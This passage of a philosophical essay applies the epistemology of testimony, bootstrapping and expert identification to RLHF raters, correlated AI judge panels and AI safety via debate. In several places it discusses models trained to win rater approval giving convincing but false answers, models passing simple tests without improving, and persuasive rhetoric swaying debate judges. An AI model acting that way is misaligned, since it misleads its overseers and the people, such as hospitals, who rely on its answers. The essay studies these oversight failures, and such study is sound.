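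Another of Wright's examples shows the difference. Jessica and Jocelyn are twins you can't tell apart. You see a girl who looks just like Jessica, conclude that she is Jessica, and infer that she is not Jocelyn. The inference is valid, but the girl's looks give you good reason to think she is Jessica only if you can already rule out Jocelyn, perhaps because you know Jocelyn is abroad. In that case you are justified in both beliefs, as closure requires. But transmission fails, because your justification for thinking she isn't Jocelyn comes from what you know about Jocelyn's trip, and looking at the girl adds nothing to it.

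The argument would work if you had seen her passport and it gave her name as Jessica. You would then have good reason to believe that she is Jessica, even if you had no idea where Jocelyn was, and you could infer that she isn't Jocelyn. The premise and the conclusion are the same as before, and only the evidence has changed. So the same argument can transmit justification for one person but not for another, depending on their evidence for the premise.

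The drug example has the same structure as the twins example. Eight of ten lay raters prefer answer A, and the developer concludes that A is right. It follows that A is not a wrong answer that merely sounds right to people without medical training. But the raters would have preferred A even if it were such an answer, so their preference can't justify the developer in ruling out that possibility. A pharmacist's confirmation of A could justify ruling it out, as the passport could in the twins example.

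### The failure in numbers

Suppose you first think there is a 40% chance that the girl is Jessica, a 40% chance that she is her twin Jocelyn, and a 20% chance that she is someone else. Only the twins would look exactly like Jessica. When you notice the resemblance, the chance that she is Jessica rises from 40% to 50%, but the chance that she isn't Jocelyn falls from 60% to 50%. So the resemblance supports the premise that she is Jessica but counts against the conclusion that she isn't Jocelyn.

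Roger White has used this kind of reasoning against certain replies to scepticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Transmission of Justification and Warrant* explain that if evidence makes a rival hypothesis more probable, it must make the denial of that hypothesis less probable. In the drug case, the rival hypothesis is that A is a convincing mistake. Suppose the developer initially gives A a 50% chance of being right, a 20% chance of being wrong but convincing, and a 30% chance of being wrong and unconvincing, and that raters reject only answers of the last sort. Their approval raises the chance that A is right from 50% to about 71%, but it also lowers the chance that A isn't a convincing mistake from 80% to about 71%, so the developer should be more worried about convincing mistakes than before.

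The twins example works differently if you know that Jocelyn is probably abroad. Say the chances are 40% for Jessica, 2% for Jocelyn and 58% for someone else. After you notice the resemblance, the chance that the girl is Jessica rises to about 95%. If a belief is justified when its probability is above 90%, you are now justified in believing that she is Jessica. But you were already justified in believing that she isn't Jocelyn, because the chance of that was 98% before you noticed the resemblance and has since fallen slightly.

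Moretti (2012), in *Wright, Okasha and Chandler on transmission failure*, builds a general definition on a threshold like this. If $t$ is the probability needed for justified belief and $p$ entails $q$, evidence $e$ gives someone a first justification for $p$ that fails to transmit to $q$ when

$$P(p) \le t, \qquad P(p \mid e) > t, \qquad P(q) > t$$

An earlier proposal by Samir Okasha required that the evidence not raise the probability of $p$ at all unless one assumes $q$. Jake Chandler objected that in standard examples the evidence raises it a little even without that assumption, as when the girl's looks raised Jessica's chances from 40% to 50%. The threshold avoids this problem because a small rise is not enough for justified belief.

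Moretti's definition covers only a belief's first justification, but a belief that is already justified can gain more support. In one of his examples, only one of 5,000 lottery tickets belongs to someone born in 1970. You are justified in believing that the winner was not born that year, but you become surer when you see that the winner's passport gives 1980 as the year of birth. Similarly, a developer who already has some reason to trust the raters could gain more reason to trust them from a suitable test.

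### Using a source to vouch for itself

A story by Jonathan Vogel suggests that a developer can't get from many cases together what a single case doesn't provide. In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum describes the story as a counterexample to reliabilism. Roxanne has never checked whether her car's fuel gauge works, though it does. One day it reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full. She can also see that the gauge reads "full", so she infers that it was right this time. She does the same the next day, when it reads "¼". After ten days, the gauge has a perfect record by her count, and she concludes that it is reliable.

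Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and most people who hear the story think Roxanne has made a mistake. She has compared the gauge only with itself. A gauge that always showed ten litres too much would have produced the same perfect record. Yet a reliabilist seems committed to approving each step, since the gauge is reliable, her eyesight is reliable, and generalising from many cases is usually a good way to reason.

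Stewart Cohen raises a related problem, which he calls the problem of easy knowledge. A table looks red, so you conclude that it is red. It follows that the table isn't a white one under a red lamp. You seem to have ruled out trick lighting without looking at the lights. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that this problem affects any view on which a source can give us knowledge before we know that the source is reliable. Requiring that we first know the source is reliable leads instead to the regress that critics of reductionism about testimony describe. That regress could lead to scepticism, so a blanket ban on trusting unchecked sources is unattractive.

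Marc Alspector-Kelly offers a more specific diagnosis. Suppose you want to know whether an informant is sincere, and you ask her. She will say yes whether or not she is. Alspector-Kelly calls her sincerity an opaque condition, because you can't learn anything from her unless it holds, but you would get the same answer if it didn't. For any test of their raters, developers can therefore usefully ask what the result would have been if the raters had been wrong.

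### What agreement with held-out ratings measures

We can answer that question for the test on held-out comparisons. Suppose one developer uses the clerks with their reference work, and another uses the lay raters who usually choose wrongly. Each model agrees with its raters on 95% of new comparisons, whether the raters are right or wrong. If each question has two possible answers, the results are as follows.

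| Raters | Raters' choices that are right | Model's agreement with held-out ratings | Model's choices that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks with a reference work | 95% | 95% | 90.5% |
| Lay raters | 20% | 95% | 23% |

The test result is the same in both rows, although one model is right almost four times as often as the other. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{P(\text{95\% agreement} \mid \text{raters usually right})}{P(\text{95\% agreement} \mid \text{raters usually wrong})} = 1$$

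The result multiplies the prior odds by 1, so a developer who began with even odds that the raters knew about drugs still has even odds afterwards. Testing on ten thousand comparisons instead of a hundred gives a more precise estimate of how well the model copies the raters, but the likelihood ratio is still 1.

A high score is evidence that the raters didn't choose at random. If they had, the model would have had no pattern to learn and would have matched only about half of their held-out choices. Roxanne could similarly have noticed if her gauge's needle had jumped about while the car was parked. But a high score doesn't show that the raters were right, because raters who always fall for a confident tone are just as predictable as those who always know the answer.

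Real models probably don't copy right and wrong choices equally well. A model that has read medical texts might copy 97% of its raters' correct choices and 90% of their mistakes. It would then agree with the clerks about 97% of the time and with the lay raters about 91% of the time, so its score would give some information about who was right. But the developer could use this information only by knowing the two copying rates, and measuring them requires knowing which choices were correct. The information would also come from the medical texts rather than from the ratings.

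The test is still useful to a developer who has separate grounds for thinking that the clerks are right 95% of the time, such as a check of their choices against clinical evidence. That developer also needs to know how well the model extends those choices to new questions, which the test measures as long as the new questions resemble those that users ask. Together, the two findings justify believing that the model is right about 90% of the time, and the justification transmits as it did in the toadstool case.

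Reasoning in the other direction is a mistake. A developer might treat the held-out ratings as an answer key, count each match as a right answer, and conclude that the model is 95% accurate. The developer could then easily cite this accurate model's agreement with the raters as a reason to trust them, which would repeat Roxanne's procedure with two gauges, one built to copy the other.

### When a second opinion adds evidence

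A similar question arises when someone hears several experts agree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If you already know the guru's opinion, learning that a thousand followers share it gives you no further reason to accept it, even though each follower is exactly as reliable as he is. So a second person can be reliable without their agreement being informative.

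Goldman works out what else is needed. Let $H$ be a claim, and let $X$ and $Y$ stand for the facts that one expert and then another believe it. The evidence from both together is

$$\frac{P(X, Y \mid H)}{P(X, Y \mid \neg H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

The first fraction on the right measures the evidence from the first expert's belief. The other measures what the second expert's agreement adds, and it exceeds 1 only if the second expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman calls someone who is equally likely to agree in both cases a non-discriminating reflector. Even someone who agrees with the first expert only 80% of the time, or 40%, adds nothing if that rate is the same for the first expert's true and false beliefs.

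The second expert can be more discriminating in two ways. They might reach the belief without relying on the first expert, for instance by running a separate experiment. Or they might listen to the first expert's reasons, think of objections the first expert had missed, and agree only after finding that the objections fail.

The model that copies 95% of its raters' choices, right or wrong, is a non-discriminating reflector, because the last fraction is 0.95/0.95, or 1. If someone already knows that the raters preferred answer A, they learn nothing more about the drugs from finding that the model gives answer A too.

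Agreement among the raters themselves is harder to assess. They worked separately, so none of them followed another, but Goldman notes that two people may both reflect some third party. A confident tone can influence raters in the same way. In the earlier example of misleading questions, each rater was right 70% of the time overall but did much worse on a fifth of the questions. A second rater agrees with the first about 79% of the time when the first is right and 51% of the time when the first is wrong. Agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the first is right by about 1.55, compared with 2.33 if the raters' mistakes were independent. If both answers were equally likely to begin with, an answer that two raters prefer is right about 78% of the time instead of 84%.

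Agreement among these raters is some evidence that they are right, but a developer could easily overestimate its strength. They agree on about 70% of questions. If their mistakes were independent, that would imply that each was right 82% of the time, but their actual accuracy is 70%. The same rate of agreement would also fit independent raters who were each right only 18% of the time, since raters can agree on wrong answers as well as right ones.

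The number of people who hold a view is only one of five kinds of evidence about experts that Goldman considers, and he thinks a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent. He wouldn't advise a novice to favour creationists over evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists. By the same reasoning, three pharmacists who each looked into the drugs separately could outweigh a hundred lay raters.

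### AI judges that make the same mistakes

Developers often replace human raters with a panel of AI models, and they may pick models from different companies. Research from the past two years gives little support to the hope that such models will make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a 2025 study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which found that on some benchmarks models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Goel and colleagues that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable.

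Kohli showed 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual records would have reached about 94%. By the formula under which Dooskin's 15 practitioners counted as fewer than two votes, the nine models counted as about 2.2. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

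Choosing models from different companies did not solve the problem, since each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined two companies' models. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Kohli took the correct answers from human raters, so an "error" in this experiment means an answer that differs from what most of them thought. Majority opinion is a reasonable standard for how people understand ordinary sentences, but not for how drugs interact.

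Hossain and colleagues asked three newer models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which of two answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, so together they were worth about 1.4 independent votes. Under Goldman's formula, if two judges are each right 92% of the time and their errors have that correlation, the second judge's agreement multiplies the odds that the first is right by about 1.6, compared with 11.5 if their errors were independent.

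Adding weaker models brought in more independent opinions. A panel of six strong models and five weaker ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes, but its majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone. A developer who wants accurate verdicts may do better with a few good judges, but independence matters more if the developer wants to treat the judges' agreement as evidence of accuracy.

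The answer key in this experiment may be unreliable. Hossain and colleagues took their questions from RewardBench 2, a set of comparisons for testing judges. Kohli avoided it because AI models had supplied some of its correct answers, including those on factual questions, so similar models would be marking one another's work. If the judges share a mistake with the models behind the key, the key counts that mistake as correct and makes the judges look better than they are. But if the key is wrong and good judges all reject its answer, they will appear to have made the same error. The true correlation could therefore be higher or lower than 0.56.

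*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares general language models with commercial systems that it calls decision models. Judges of both kinds agreed with each other more than with the correct labels, and the language models repeated nearly all of one system's confident errors. The judges may have had similar training, or they may all have read instructions too literally. The human raters may also have followed unwritten conventions, in which case some of the "errors" might be the raters' own quirks. The data could not separate these explanations.

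### If some circular reasoning is acceptable

Some philosophers think transmission failure is much rarer than Wright believes. Tucker (2010), in *When Transmission Fails*, argues that a competent deduction fails to transmit justification only if it is premise-circular, meaning the person already relied on the conclusion in arriving at the premise. A deduction is competent, in his sense, if the premise is justified and supports the conclusion, and the person has no relevant defeater. If you count 25 people in a room and infer that there are fewer than 100, what you saw supports the conclusion just as directly as it supports the premise. Tucker thinks it would be absurd to reject the inference for that reason.

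According to James Pryor's view of perception, which he calls dogmatism, if a table looks red to you, you have some justification for believing it is red, even if you have no prior reason to rule out trick lighting. You lose this justification only if you acquire a defeater. On this view, you can then infer that the table isn't white under a red lamp. McBride (2017), in *The Problem of Easy Knowledge*, develops a reply to Cohen that dogmatists can use.

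Tucker and Pryor can still explain why such arguments seem bad, because they distinguish justifying a conclusion from resolving doubt about it. Someone who already suspects trick lighting can't reasonably trust the table's apparent colour, and so can't use it to dispel the suspicion. But on Tucker's view, someone who has never thought about the lighting can justifiably infer from the table's being red that the lighting isn't misleading. Wright seems to assume that an argument must resolve doubt to justify its conclusion, and Tucker is right that this assumption needs defending.

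A non-reductionist about testimony could extend this to raters. If people's word gives us some justification by default, then a developer who has never wondered whether raters fall for confident answers could trust them about A and infer that A didn't fool them. This is coherent, but it offers little help in the drug case, because the developer knows that the raters had no medical training, and that defeats the default justification. A developer who trusts them anyway, on the assumption that this answer didn't fool them, can't then infer that it didn't, because the argument would be premise-circular even by Tucker's standard. Tucker's principle also doesn't cover Roxanne's last step, from ten successes to general reliability, because the principle applies only to deductions and that step is a generalisation.

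Reliabilists can also defend bootstrapping more directly. In *Proper bootstrapping*, Douven and Kelp (2013) argue that not all such reasoning should be rejected and that fairly modest restrictions are enough to answer the objection to reliabilism. Some ways of checking a source against itself are useful. If Roxanne drives 300 miles and the gauge still reads "full", she has learned that it is broken. A developer can likewise screen raters for consistency. These checks are informative because a bad source could fail them, but a consistently wrong source would pass.

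A reliabilist might go further and say that Roxanne is justified, because her gauge and every step of her reasoning are reliable. The developer who used the clerks would then be justified in trusting the clerks after seeing 95% agreement. The developer who used lay raters saw the same 95% and reached the same conclusion by the same steps, but would not be justified. On this view, the difference between the two developers comes entirely from the raters and not from the test.

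Reliabilists also have their own reason to be wary of the procedure, because it gives a favourable verdict on any raters whose choices are predictable. If half of such groups are usually wrong about drugs, half of the favourable verdicts are false. Reliabilists could respond by describing the process more narrowly, as "using this procedure on good raters", but a developer who doesn't know whether the raters are good can't tell whether that description applies. If a hospital asks how the developer knows that the raters weren't fooled, the 95% figure doesn't answer the question, because a developer whose raters had been fooled could report the same figure.

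## How a non-expert can tell which expert to trust

Suppose the developer consults two pharmacologists to answer the hospital, and one thinks the combination is safe while the other thinks it is dangerous. The developer, who has never studied pharmacology, must decide which to believe. Goldman calls this the novice/two-expert problem. Novices, in his sense, have no opinions about the subject, or too little confidence in their opinions to use them to settle the dispute. The developer therefore can't compare each answer with what they already know about drugs, as a third pharmacologist could.

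Burge's Acceptance Principle gives the developer a right to believe either pharmacologist, so it doesn't help when the two contradict each other. The philosopher John Hardwig concluded that a layperson's trust in experts has to be blind, because the layperson doesn't have the experts' reasons. Goldman replies that the layperson can still have reasons to think that an expert's reasons are good. For example, a juror who didn't see a crime can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is.

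Goldman considers five sources of evidence that might help a novice decide which expert to trust. He was writing about people, but each has a counterpart in how developers supervise AI models.

| Evidence about an expert | Counterpart in overseeing AI models |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Debate, in which models argue before a judge |
| Agreement of other experts | Ensembles, in which several models answer or judge the same question |
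| Appraisal by meta-experts, who assess other experts | Evaluations, in which specialists or other models rate a model |
| Interests and biases | Attention to what a model's training rewarded |
| Track record | Tests on questions with checkable answers |

### Arguments

One way the pharmacologists' arguments might help the developer is if the developer can judge them directly, by having good reason to believe an argument's premises and to think that they support its conclusion. This is rarely possible, because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice can't tell whether they are true. An example is "The first drug slows the clearance of the second." Premises that a novice can check are exoteric, such as "The trial had forty patients," which anyone can look up in the published report.

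Alternatively, the developer could judge the experts by how they perform in the debate. Suppose one pharmacologist answers every objection, while her opponent leaves several of her objections unanswered. The best explanation may be that she knows more, in which case she is more likely to be right. Goldman calls this indirect argumentative justification. It requires less knowledge, but the developer still has to tell whether a reply meets the objection. Goldman warns that speed and smoothness are even weaker signs of expertise, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have them too.

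Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, doubts that an expert's performance in debate tells a layperson much, because even a quack can produce replies and a layperson can't judge whether they are good. This goes a little too far, since anyone can notice when an expert contradicts what she said a minute ago. But performance becomes weaker evidence the harder people work on it. Suppose that when two uncoached experts disagree, the one who is right looks better 80% of the time. A developer who starts with even odds should be 80% confident in whoever looks better. If coaching lowers the figure to 55%, the same exchange gives the developer almost no reason to prefer either expert. Training models to win debates is coaching of this kind, although the formal case for debate relies less on overall impressions than on narrowing a dispute to a point the judge can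 check.

Hrishikesh Joshi gives public exchanges a larger role. According to Levy's *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, Joshi holds that people lose their warrant for believing experts when they meet objections, even poor ones, that they don't see the experts properly address. If that were right, anyone with a model that can write thousands of objections could take away people's warrant for believing their pharmacists without finding a single mistake.

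### Agreement and appraisal

If most other pharmacologists think the combination is dangerous, that seems a good reason to believe it is. But the developer has to know who counts as a pharmacologist and whether these experts are just repeating one another, since agreement from someone who would have agreed whether or not the claim was true adds no evidence.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that novices can't judge whether experts are independent of one another. Scientists routinely and properly depend on each other. A biologist accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust, and co-authors often couldn't repeat each other's work. So a novice who finds that experts rely on one another has learned very little. The novice needs to know whether they rely on one another too much, and how much is too much varies by field. People who reject the consensus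 on climate change exploit this difficulty by calling the consensus groupthink. Developers are somewhat better off with ensembles of AI models, because researchers can measure how often the models make the same mistakes. But they need correct answers to do that, so this evidence about agreement depends on a track record.

The developer could also ask what other experts think of the two pharmacologists, or look at their degrees, licences and prizes. Goldman points out that credentials partly reflect agreement, because authorities usually certify people who have learned the methods and facts that those authorities consider basic. The developer then has to know which authorities deserve trust. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, describes sham institutions, professional ratings that call nearly everyone excellent, and industries that set up their own journals. Genuine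 credentials can mislead too. Levy mentions Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences who supported campaigns to cast doubt on established science.

Credentials also go out of date. Grundmann gives the example of Peter Duesberg, who made his name as a virologist and later denied that HIV causes AIDS. An evaluation of an AI model can become outdated much faster, because further training may change the model within days. If the evaluators are AI models, the developer also needs evidence of how reliable they are.

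### Interests

Novices can often find out who pays an expert, and the source of the money can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of published studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies did. Bias may not explain the whole difference, since companies may choose to study the drugs that look most promising. But if a company's study conflicted with a nonprofit's, a reader who knew only who sponsored each would have good reason to give the company's less weight.

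Checking for conflicts of interest works best when only one expert has something to gain. Levy notes that climate scientists' opponents accuse them of chasing grants, and that many scientists do depend on grants and care about prestige. He thinks the accusation is wrong, but also that a novice who seriously wonders whom to trust can't easily tell that it is. Goldman adds that a bias shared by a whole field is especially hard to notice, because the other experts a novice might ask share it too.

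The developer of an AI model chose the reward model and knows who the raters were, whereas nobody can list everything that has influenced a human expert such as a pharmacologist. This knowledge mostly gives the developer reasons to doubt a model. If training rewarded two models for winning over the same lay raters, the developer has a reason to doubt both, but that doesn't help in choosing between them.

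### Track record

Goldman considers track record the best of the five sources. To use it, the developer has to know which of a pharmacologist's past answers were right, but this doesn't always require expertise, because Goldman argues that a question can be esoteric at one time and exoteric later. Few people can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see for themselves. Similarly, a car owner who doesn't know what is wrong with an engine can see that it runs after the repair.

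Success is also better evidence of expertise when it would be hard to achieve by luck. Someone who guesses the answers to ten yes-or-no questions gets them all right about once in 1,024 attempts, so a developer who tried a thousand versions of a model, all of them guessing, would expect about one to pass. Goldman points out that many practical questions have far more than two possible answers. A doctor who repeatedly picks an effective medicine from tens of thousands is very unlikely to be guessing.

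Track records can also support the other sources. If a pharmacologist has often been right, the people she trained or recommends are probably competent too. On this view, credentials and agreement are valuable because someone at some point checked experts' claims against the facts.

The method has limits. Grundmann notes that historians, mathematicians and philosophers make few predictions that a layperson could check, and that scientists confirm many of theirs in laboratories, where outsiders can't interpret the results. Levy points out that success at one task may not show success at another. If your new brake pads work well, you know the mechanic is good at fitting brake pads, but not whether you needed them. He allows that anyone can tell whether ChatGPT is working as designed or producing nonsense. But answer A about the two drugs would look as if ChatGPT were working as designed.

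### Whether using the evidence takes expertise

Philosophers say an expert trespasses when she settles questions in someone else's field by her own assessment of the evidence, as when a virologist decides whether the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its economic costs. Such judgments are usually unreliable, so learning that a belief came from trespassing is a defeater for it. Levy's criticisms of the five sources add up to a general argument that a novice who uses Goldman's criteria to choose between experts is doing much the same thing with even less preparation. Deciding whether a consensus is independent enough, or whether an expert's funding has distorted her work, takes knowledge of the field.

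Levy claims that these criteria extend trust people already have and can't provide its foundation, though he doesn't deny that people use them and often gain knowledge by doing so. Someone who trusts the major universities will trust the people they employ, while someone who trusts a group of dissidents will trust the people that group endorses, and may check credentials just as carefully. So the criteria can't show which of the two is trusting well. Levy recommends that societies instead make reliable sources more visible and limit the influence of people who profit from confusion, much as regulation and trade associations helped buyers trust sellers they didn't know.

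Grundmann offers one way to resist this conclusion. He thinks laypeople can treat working scientists as experts, at least in a minimal sense, because science selects its members through training, open competition and criticism. They can then follow the scientific consensus unless they learn that this selection has broken down, as it did under Lysenko in the Soviet Union. The advice is sensible, but most people have learned how science selects its members from teachers and journalists, so following it looks like a case of the extended trust that Levy describes. It also doesn't transfer easily to AI models, because no scientific community has admitted them through this process.

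A stronger reply starts from track records that anyone can check. Levy accepts that such records exist but thinks they rarely help with persistent disputes, because a dispute they could settle would usually be over already. This explains well why novices find the public controversies he discusses so hard, but it doesn't apply to a new, untested model. A developer can choose questions in advance, withhold the answers and see how the model does, without waiting for a dispute to arise.

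Expertise also comes in degrees, and Levy himself suggests that choosing between two answers may take less of it than working out the answer alone. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers can defend themselves by citing relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, if they also have a refined sense of how and to whom to defer. A developer who has learned how drug trials work and asks a statistician about the statistics is in a better position than one who judges the pharmacologists by their manner.

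Sometimes a developer only needs to extend trust they already have. If the developer has good reason to trust a group of pharmacists, and the model's answers match the pharmacists' findings on a fair sample of questions, the developer gains a justified belief about the model. Levy's argument is therefore strongest against novices who don't already have good reason to trust any experts, and those novices need the most help.

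### Experts who want something from the novice

Guerrero argues that a novice has no default right to believe an expert when both know who the expert is and the expert's interests differ enough from the novice's to give some reason for doubt. A surgeon explaining why an operation went badly is an example. Even if the surgeon knows the truth and tells it, the patient may not gain knowledge, because the patient could so easily have believed a surgeon who was covering up a mistake. Guerrero concedes that this second claim depends on a disputed account of what knowledge requires. By contrast, strangers giving directions have little reason to mislead anyone, and Guerrero thinks philosophers of testimony have paid too much attention to them.

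A novice may need to answer four separate questions: whether someone is an expert, whether she is more expert than a rival, whether she is sincere, and whether this particular statement is likely to be true. A model trained to win approval could do well on the first two and badly on the others. It might have learned more about drugs from medical texts than any pharmacist knows and still give the answer that lay raters like, even when that answer is false.

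Guerrero wants evidence of an expert's integrity as well as success. Warning signs include using data selectively, refusing to let others examine one's work, and repeating a publicly refuted claim without responding to the refutation. He also proposes a database from which courts or journalists could draw experts' names at random, so that they couldn't choose an expert who agrees with them. A developer could apply the same idea by having pharmacists check a random sample of a model's answers instead of a hand-picked one.

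Another option is to bring the expert's interests closer to the novice's. Before the year 2000, when people feared that a date error would disable computers, the officials in charge of preparing China Southern Airlines' systems were to be in the air at midnight on New Year's Eve, which gave them a strong reason to get the work right. But Guerrero warns that rewards can encourage the wrong behavior, as when executives whose pay depends on the share price commit fraud to raise it. Wen's programming models likewise learned to pass two simple tests without becoming much better at writing correct programs. Guerrero adds that when incentives work, they make trust in experts unnecessary more than they justify it.

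### Fields in which only experts can recognise experts

Whether a novice can find a usable track record depends partly on the subject. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls a field obvious if ordinary adults can see whether its results succeed. Aeronautical engineering is obvious because anyone can see that planes rarely crash. In a subtle field such as number theory, an outsider can't tell a good proof from nonsense.

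A novice can still assess a subtle field if it has links to an obvious one. Nguyen's example is particle physics. He can't judge it himself, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that nuclear reactors work. Programs that check formal proofs provide a similar link for number theory, although an outsider must trust that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended.

Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if it is subtle and has no such links. He thinks morality and aesthetics are plausible examples. On a cognitive island, people have to use their own judgment of the subject to choose advisers, so those with poor judgment choose poor advisers, who make their judgment worse. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and emphasises that careful and honest people can fall into one. He thinks expert advice can still help there, because someone with fairly good judgment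 can find an adviser who improves it.

Pharmacology isn't an island, because outsiders can see whether patients recover or become ill. But the harm from a rare interaction may take years to appear, and doctors may blame something else. Nguyen suggests the name "cognitive swamp" for fields like high finance, where outsiders can check results only with difficulty. Some drug questions are like this, and they carry a similar risk of an echo chamber. If lay raters reward confident answers, and then learn what a good answer looks like by reading what the model writes, each round of training could strengthen the original mistake.

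### Whether experts are reliable at all

In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi doubts that finding a real expert would help a novice much. He argues that an expert's opinion is evidence only if experts are reliable, and that under uncertainty they often do no better than novices or chance. Being right 55% of the time would not be enough to make them reliable. He relies partly on Philip Tetlock's long-term research, which found that predictions by academics, economists, policymakers and journalists were only slightly more accurate than chance. Mizrahi also searched for studies comparing experts' biases with novices' and found 17 relevant ones, none of which reported that experts were immune to bias.

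Seidel (2014), in *Throwing The Baby Out With The Water*, replied to an earlier version of Mizrahi's argument. He points out that predictions are riskier than most of what experts say. A historian who is poor at forecasting wars may still be excellent at dating past ones. Fields also differ, and Mizrahi's evidence came mostly from politics, medicine, psychology and economics, where many factors interact. Seidel further argues that people who do no better than chance aren't really experts, but he acknowledges that this argument could be used to protect expertise from any evidence against it. The argument also does little to help novices, who need to know which of the people called experts really are experts.

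Mizrahi's newer argument from bias is weaker than his argument from accuracy, because showing that experts are biased doesn't show that they are unreliable. A pharmacist, for example, may be overconfident, just as laypeople are, and still be right about drug interactions 90% of the time when laypeople are right 20% of the time.

Bach, in *In Defence of Armchair Expertise*, reports that experts in stock brokerage, clinical psychiatry and long-term political forecasting are usually thought to fail because they get little feedback during training about whether their judgments were right. This explanation supports Seidel's view that reliability varies by field. It is also worrying for RLHF, because a rater who never learns which answers were correct gets none of this feedback, even after comparing thousands of them. That applies to pharmacists as well as laypeople, although pharmacists bring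 knowledge they acquired elsewhere.

Mizrahi suggests that algorithms and AI could replace expert opinion where they are more reliable. He may be right, but someone has to establish where that is, and the studies he cites do so by testing them on particular tasks. His alternative to trusting experts therefore also depends on track records.

### When the expert is a model trained to win the judge's approval

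Training a model for approval weakens evidence to the extent that the evidence depends on the judge's own impressions. Performance in an argument suffers most, because such training can reward fluent replies and an air of mastery. The exoteric part of an argument, which a non-expert can check, remains useful. If a model quotes a drug's official leaflet, the judge can look for the sentence in the leaflet, and the model's persuasiveness doesn't affect whether it is there. The judge must still consider what the model left out.

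Agreement and appraisal are only partly useful for judging a model. A second model that learned from the same raters may agree with the first because it learned to please them in the same way. Pharmacists who investigate the question for themselves provide much better evidence. They are also harder to sway with a confident tone, but it can still happen, so it helps if they work out their own answers before they see the model's.

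The judge can still make full use of knowing what the training rewarded, since that knowledge doesn't depend on anything the model does. But it mainly gives the judge a reason for doubt, which other evidence has to overcome.

Of the ways a non-expert can judge an expert, checking the track record works best for a model, provided three conditions are met. The outcome must show which answers were right, without relying on the judge's opinion. The questions must be new to the model, because otherwise a good score may only mean that it has learned the test. They must also resemble the questions people will rely on the model to answer, which is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose a model correctly answers 95% of the questions that can be checked quickly but 60% of those that can't, because training corrected its mistakes only on the first kind. A test made up of quickly checked questions would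 give it a score of 95%, which would badly mislead a hospital that wanted help with the second kind. To measure the model's accuracy on those, the developer would have to pick some of the hospital's own questions at random after the model had answered them, and pay for the slow investigation that each one requires.

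## How debate is meant to let a non-expert judge well

Investigating each of the hospital's questions in full would be slow, and the developer would often need experts to do it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a way for a judge to settle a large question by examining only a small part of it. Two models argue for competing answers, and each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

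### A dispute that narrows to one question

In a debate, two models see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information. One model's win is the other's loss, so neither gains by going easy on its opponent. During training, a model debates copies of itself many times, and the developer reinforces the behavior that wins. The trained model can then answer questions without a debate.

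In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They don't compare the beaches or the weather, because Bob wins if Alice can't answer his point about the passport.

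The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows a single path through it. If both sides argue well, that path is evidence about the whole tree. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where an amateur can't evaluate a professional's moves but can watch two professionals play one game and get a good idea of which is better.

The narrowing is easiest to see in a dispute about a count. Irving and colleagues use the number of primes below some large number, but the same method works for medical records. Suppose the hospital has records of 128 patients who took both drugs, and Alice claims that exactly 31 had a harmful reaction. She must also say how many of the 31 are in the first 64 records and how many are in the last 64. If her total is wrong, at least one of these two numbers is also wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits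 that group of 64 in the same way. After seven splits, they disagree about a single patient, and the judge reads one record instead of 128.

The proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to keep the story consistent at every split, while an honest opponent needs to find only one flaw. They say whether the claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. Style may also affect the verdict. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), a study of 369 people, found that manipulative rhetoric shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using it, whether or not that side was right.

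Irving and colleagues also prove a theorem about ideal debates. Let $H(q, x_0, x_1, \dots)$ be the judge's verdict on question $q$ after the statements $x_0, x_1, \dots$, with 1 meaning that Alice wins. Alice can force a win if

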